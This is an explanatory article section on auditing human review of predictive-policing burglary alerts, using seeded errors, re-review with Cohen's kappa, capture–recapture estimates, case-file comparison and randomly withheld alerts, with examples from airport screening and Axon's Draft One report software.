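Released alerts are even harder to judge because of the extra patrols. Gerstner used GPS data to measure how long police vehicles stayed within 500 metres of each burglary in the Baden-Württemberg experiment. They spent on average 147 per cent more time there while a released alert was active than in the two weeks before.

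A department has to assess the quality of the input separately from the outcome of the forecast. An investigator can often tell from the evidence whether a single alert was faulty, but the department can judge whether the forecasts are useful only by looking at many alerts.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | The share of known faults that reviewers catch | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant | Preparing realistic records |
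| Independent re-review | How often two reviewers agree | Faults that both overlook | A second analyst's time |
| Comparison with the case file | Errors that looked normal on the morning | Errors that investigators never corrected | Months of waiting |
| Random release | Burglary risk with and without an alert | Why a particular verdict was wrong | Possibly some preventable burglaries |

### Planting known errors

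In a seeded-error test, a colleague who doesn't review alerts copies some old burglary records and puts one error in each. The colleague might move the burglary back four days, place it in another suburb or change the officer's notes so that the thief seems to have entered only the cellar. The altered copies and some unaltered ones then appear among the morning's real alerts. The operator reviews them all as usual, and the system removes the test alerts before anyone can write a memo about them.

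The unaltered copies are necessary because an operator who rejected everything would catch every planted fault. They show how many valid alerts the operator wrongly rejects while catching the faulty ones.

If the reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is 70 per cent. Twenty cases are few, so the true rate could be quite different. A common formula for the 95 per cent interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is:

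(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.7), *n* is the number of planted faults (20) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent, so the test can't distinguish a team that misses half the faults from one that misses a sixth. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60 and 78 per cent.

A police department would struggle to plant 100 faults without operators noticing. Adding 20 faulty copies to the 308 alerts from the Baden-Württemberg pilot would make about one alert in 16 a test. With 100 copies, about one in four would be a test, and operators would soon be looking for tests instead of reviewing burglaries. Several departments could pool their results, or operators could work through a batch of old cases in an afternoon, which is quicker. But operators who know they are being tested probably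 read more carefully than they do between telephone calls.

Some faults are also hard to plant without revealing the test. An operator who phones the reporting officer about an altered record will discover the test immediately. To prevent this, the department could brief the officer in advance and supply an answer, or it could test only faults that are visible on the screen.

### False bombs at the airport

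Airports have for years tested the security officers who screen passengers' bags. Software inserts stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images and records whether the screener notices them. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was one of the inserted pictures. If it was, the screener must look at the bag again without it.

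Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied how many inserted images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They analysed 1.2 million of these images, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

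They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With 20 images instead of 100, *k* is 0.2 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.32. If burglary operators differ about as much as screeners do, and each is tested on 20 planted faults, about two-thirds of the variation in their scores would be due to chance. With so few tests, a department should judge the review process as a whole and not punish or reward individuals.

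The test also became less informative as screeners improved. By the last half-year, average detection had risen above 90 per cent, most scores were bunched near the top, and the test needed 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy images. A burglary team's test will have the same problem if it uses the same misplaced suburb every month.

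Screeners who detect more inserted threats also seem to detect more real ones. The airport sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners caught them 79 per cent of the time in the tests analysed. Screeners whose detection rate on inserted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50 per cent higher odds of passing such a test. But screeners found inserted threats more often than real items. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the inserted images to be unrealistic. A team that catches 70 per cent of planted faults may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones.

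Inserting threats can also improve performance by making threats less rare. This benefit lasts only as long as the tests continue, so the measured rate may be better than the team's usual one. A screener who has just spotted a fake bomb may also assume the rest of the bag is safe. Similarly, a fault planted in a real alert could distract the operator from a genuine error, so it is better to plant it in a copied record.

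Buser and colleagues had no usable figures on false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. Some systems for checked luggage avoid this problem by showing screeners complete stored images of bags, including harmless ones. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends using a large library of representative items and allowing for how hard each one is to see.

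### Squirrels in a police report

At least one company sells police software that can plant errors for officers to find. Axon, an American supplier of body cameras, sells Draft One, which turns the sound recorded by an officer's camera into a draft report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an optional setting that adds obvious errors to each draft. In one example, a spy network turns out to be trained squirrels. The officer can't submit the report or copy the full draft until these errors are gone.

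The setting seems to be unpopular. Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies said they wouldn't use it, according to Stanley's ACLU paper, *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (2024).

Removing a squirrel from a report proves that an officer looked at one sentence, but not that they would notice a subtler mistake. EFF (2025), an American digital rights organisation, asks what happens if someone says "yeah" only to show that they are listening and the software treats it as agreement or a confession. That error would be harder to notice because it would look normal in a report.

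The setting also works better as a safeguard than as a measurement. The software blocks a report until every planted error is gone, so every submitted report has a perfect score. A more useful figure would be the share of errors officers removed before first trying to submit, but the audit entries listed in the guide don't include it.

Another optional setting requires officers to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, but deleting a planted error doesn't. An officer could meet this target by rearranging sentences and still leave a false statement in place. An officer with an accurate draft would have to change it unnecessarily.

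### Reviewing a random sample again

Re-review uses real alerts, so nobody has to invent a convincing fault. At the end of each month, someone draws a random sample of past alerts and gives a second analyst the records as they stood on the morning of the decision, without the first verdict. The second analyst writes down a verdict and a reason. The two analysts then examine the cases where they disagree, with a third person if necessary.

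The sample should include rejected alerts, which are easy to miss because there are so few. In Baden-Württemberg, a department could have re-reviewed all 35 rejections and a random 70 of the 272 acceptances. At ten minutes each, that would have taken 17.5 hours over 11 months. If seven of the 70 acceptances proved faulty, the department would estimate that about 27 of the 272 were faulty.

The plain rate of agreement can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If two analysts review 100 alerts, both accept 80, both reject six, and each accepts seven that the other rejects, they agree 86 per cent of the time. But each accepts 87 per cent of the alerts, and two people who accepted that share at random would agree about 77 per cent of the time (0.87² + 0.13²).

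A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

The analysts achieved only 38 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. In a department that accepts nearly everything, two people may agree often just because both usually say yes.

The disagreements can be more useful than the score. If half of them concern alerts with a witness, the department needs a rule about witnesses.

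### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Two independent reviews also allow a rough estimate of the faults that both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with eight in common. Together they have found 14 different faults. The second reviewer found eight of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If that reviewer finds two-thirds of all faults, then 10 is two-thirds of the total, which must be 15:

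12 × 10 / 8 = 15

One fault has therefore escaped both reviewers. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count how many of the marked fish are in the next.

The method works only if the faults one reviewer finds are no more likely than the others to be found by the second reviewer. In practice, some faults are easy for everyone to find. If there were 20 faults, reviewers who found 12 and 10 of them independently would share about six, and the formula would correctly give 20. But if both noticed the same obvious contradictions, they might share eight. The formula would then give 15, and the department would think it had missed one fault when it had missed six.

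Faults that neither reviewer can see are a bigger problem for the estimate. If officers entered drilled windows as "levered", those errors would appear on neither reviewer's list, and the estimate would stay at 15 no matter how many there were. Reviewers with shared blind spots miss the same faults, which makes joint misses more common and the estimate too low.

Mistaken findings make the estimate too high. If two of the four faults that only the first reviewer reported turn out to be sound alerts, the estimate falls to 10 × 10 / 8, or 12.5. Someone therefore has to confirm each fault before calculating the estimate.

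The seeded errors give a second estimate of the total number of real errors. If the same two reviewers together catch 70 per cent of the seeded errors and find 14 real ones, the total is about 14 / 0.7, or 20. With the interval of 48 to 85 per cent for the catch rate, the total could be from 16 to 29. This assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the estimate from seeding is well above the one from the overlap, the reviewers may be missing the same errors.

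### Waiting for the case file

Some errors look normal on the morning of the analysis, and the department can find them only once it has better information. It keeps a copy of each provisional record and, perhaps three months later, asks someone who doesn't know the verdict to compare it with the investigators' case file. That person checks the time, address, method of entry and stolen goods, and whether the police have identified a suspect.

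Each difference then belongs in one of three groups. The operator could have seen some errors on the screen, such as a contradiction between the code and the notes. A phone call would have revealed others, such as an arrest nobody had entered. The rest were impossible to discover at the time, so it would be unfair to count them against the operator. Training can't remove these errors, so if most errors are in this last group, the department should spend its money on better reporting rather than more review.

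The department can also rerun the software on the corrected records. Suppose the provisional records produced 20 alerts and the corrected ones produce 22, with 17 in common. Then three of the original alerts depended on bad data, and five alerts were missed because of it.

This test needs staff with access to investigations. The case file can also be wrong. If nobody returned to the flat, the file may repeat the patrol officer's mistake. Unsolved burglaries probably receive fewer corrections than solved ones, so a file without changes is weak evidence that the original record was accurate.

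### Withholding alerts at random

The previous tests can show that operators recognise bad records, but not that burglaries follow the alerts they accept more often than the ones they reject. To test this, the department can withhold some accepted alerts at random, as Baden-Württemberg did, and compare how often burglaries follow the withheld alerts and the rejected ones.

The released alerts must be comparable to those held back, and random selection alone doesn't ensure this when there are few alerts. In Karlsruhe, 13 automatic alerts were released and six were held back, while seven operator forecasts were released and 14 were held back. A computer could instead pair alerts of the same type from the same headquarters and release one from each pair.

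The department also needs to define a follow-up burglary before it sees the results, so that nobody can pick the definition that gives the more convenient answer. When Gerstner counted follow-up burglaries within 500 metres, the difference in how common they were after released and withheld operator forecasts could have been due to chance. Under the software company's wider definition, they were significantly more common after released forecasts.

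Police still patrol near a burglary when the alert for it is withheld. In Stuttgart, police vehicles spent 178 per cent more time than before near burglaries with a released alert and 86 per cent more near those with a withheld one. In Karlsruhe, the increases were 31 and 24 per cent. Releasing an alert there changed patrols so little that it could hardly have affected burglars much.

The greatest obstacle is the small number of rejected alerts. In the experiment, another burglary followed 21 per cent of all withheld alerts. If the true figure for rejected alerts were 10 per cent, the department would need about 166 alerts of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At a rate of 35 rejections in 11 months, collecting enough rejected alerts would take more than four years.

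The ethical objection is that the police would knowingly withhold a warning they believed in. Gerstner answers that nobody had proved that the alerts prevented burglaries, and that the patrols might have been more useful elsewhere. If each released alert prevented 0.29 burglaries, withholding 76 alerts allowed about 22 burglaries. But acting on those 76 would have taken about 5,000 hours of police work, based on the average hours per alert in each city.

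The experiment is therefore defensible only while the benefit is in real doubt. Residents can't consent to it individually, so someone outside the project should approve it and decide in advance when to stop. Operators should be able to release an alert if a particular person may be in danger, and should record every exception. The department shouldn't release alerts it knows are faulty, since officers might stop people without good reason. For software that identifies suspects, this rules out randomly releasing matches that a reviewer has rejected.

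### What the log must hold

None of these tests is possible if the department keeps only the final verdict. Its log needs at least five things.

| Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The version of the data, with the software settings | A later correction makes it look as if the operator overlooked something |
| Each reviewer's first verdict, from before any discussion | Agreement looks perfect because one reviewer gave way |
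| The reason and its source | Nobody can tell a good rejection from a lucky one |
| The time spent | Ten approvals in a minute look like ten careful reviews |
| Later corrections, with dates | The department can't separate bad data from bad judgement |

When EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, the software didn't keep its first draft, and a product manager at Axon said that this was "by design". Nobody could compare the draft with the finished report, so nobody could count the errors that officers had corrected or added. Axon's 2026 guide describes a new option for American agencies to keep the original draft, but it is off by default. Even with the option on, the software doesn't save the versions in between.

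Software should record times and versions automatically. Officers in Baden-Württemberg entered by hand the hours they had spent on each alert. Gerstner compared these entries with the number of officers multiplied by the length of the operation, and only about 40 per cent matched exactly. Some of the entries that didn't match may still be correct, since not every officer stays for the whole operation, but the data can't show which.

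The time an operator spends on an alert can also be a misleading measure of how carefully they checked it. An operator who spends 20 minutes may have called the investigators or taken a break. If supervisors set a minimum time, operators can leave the record open until it has passed.
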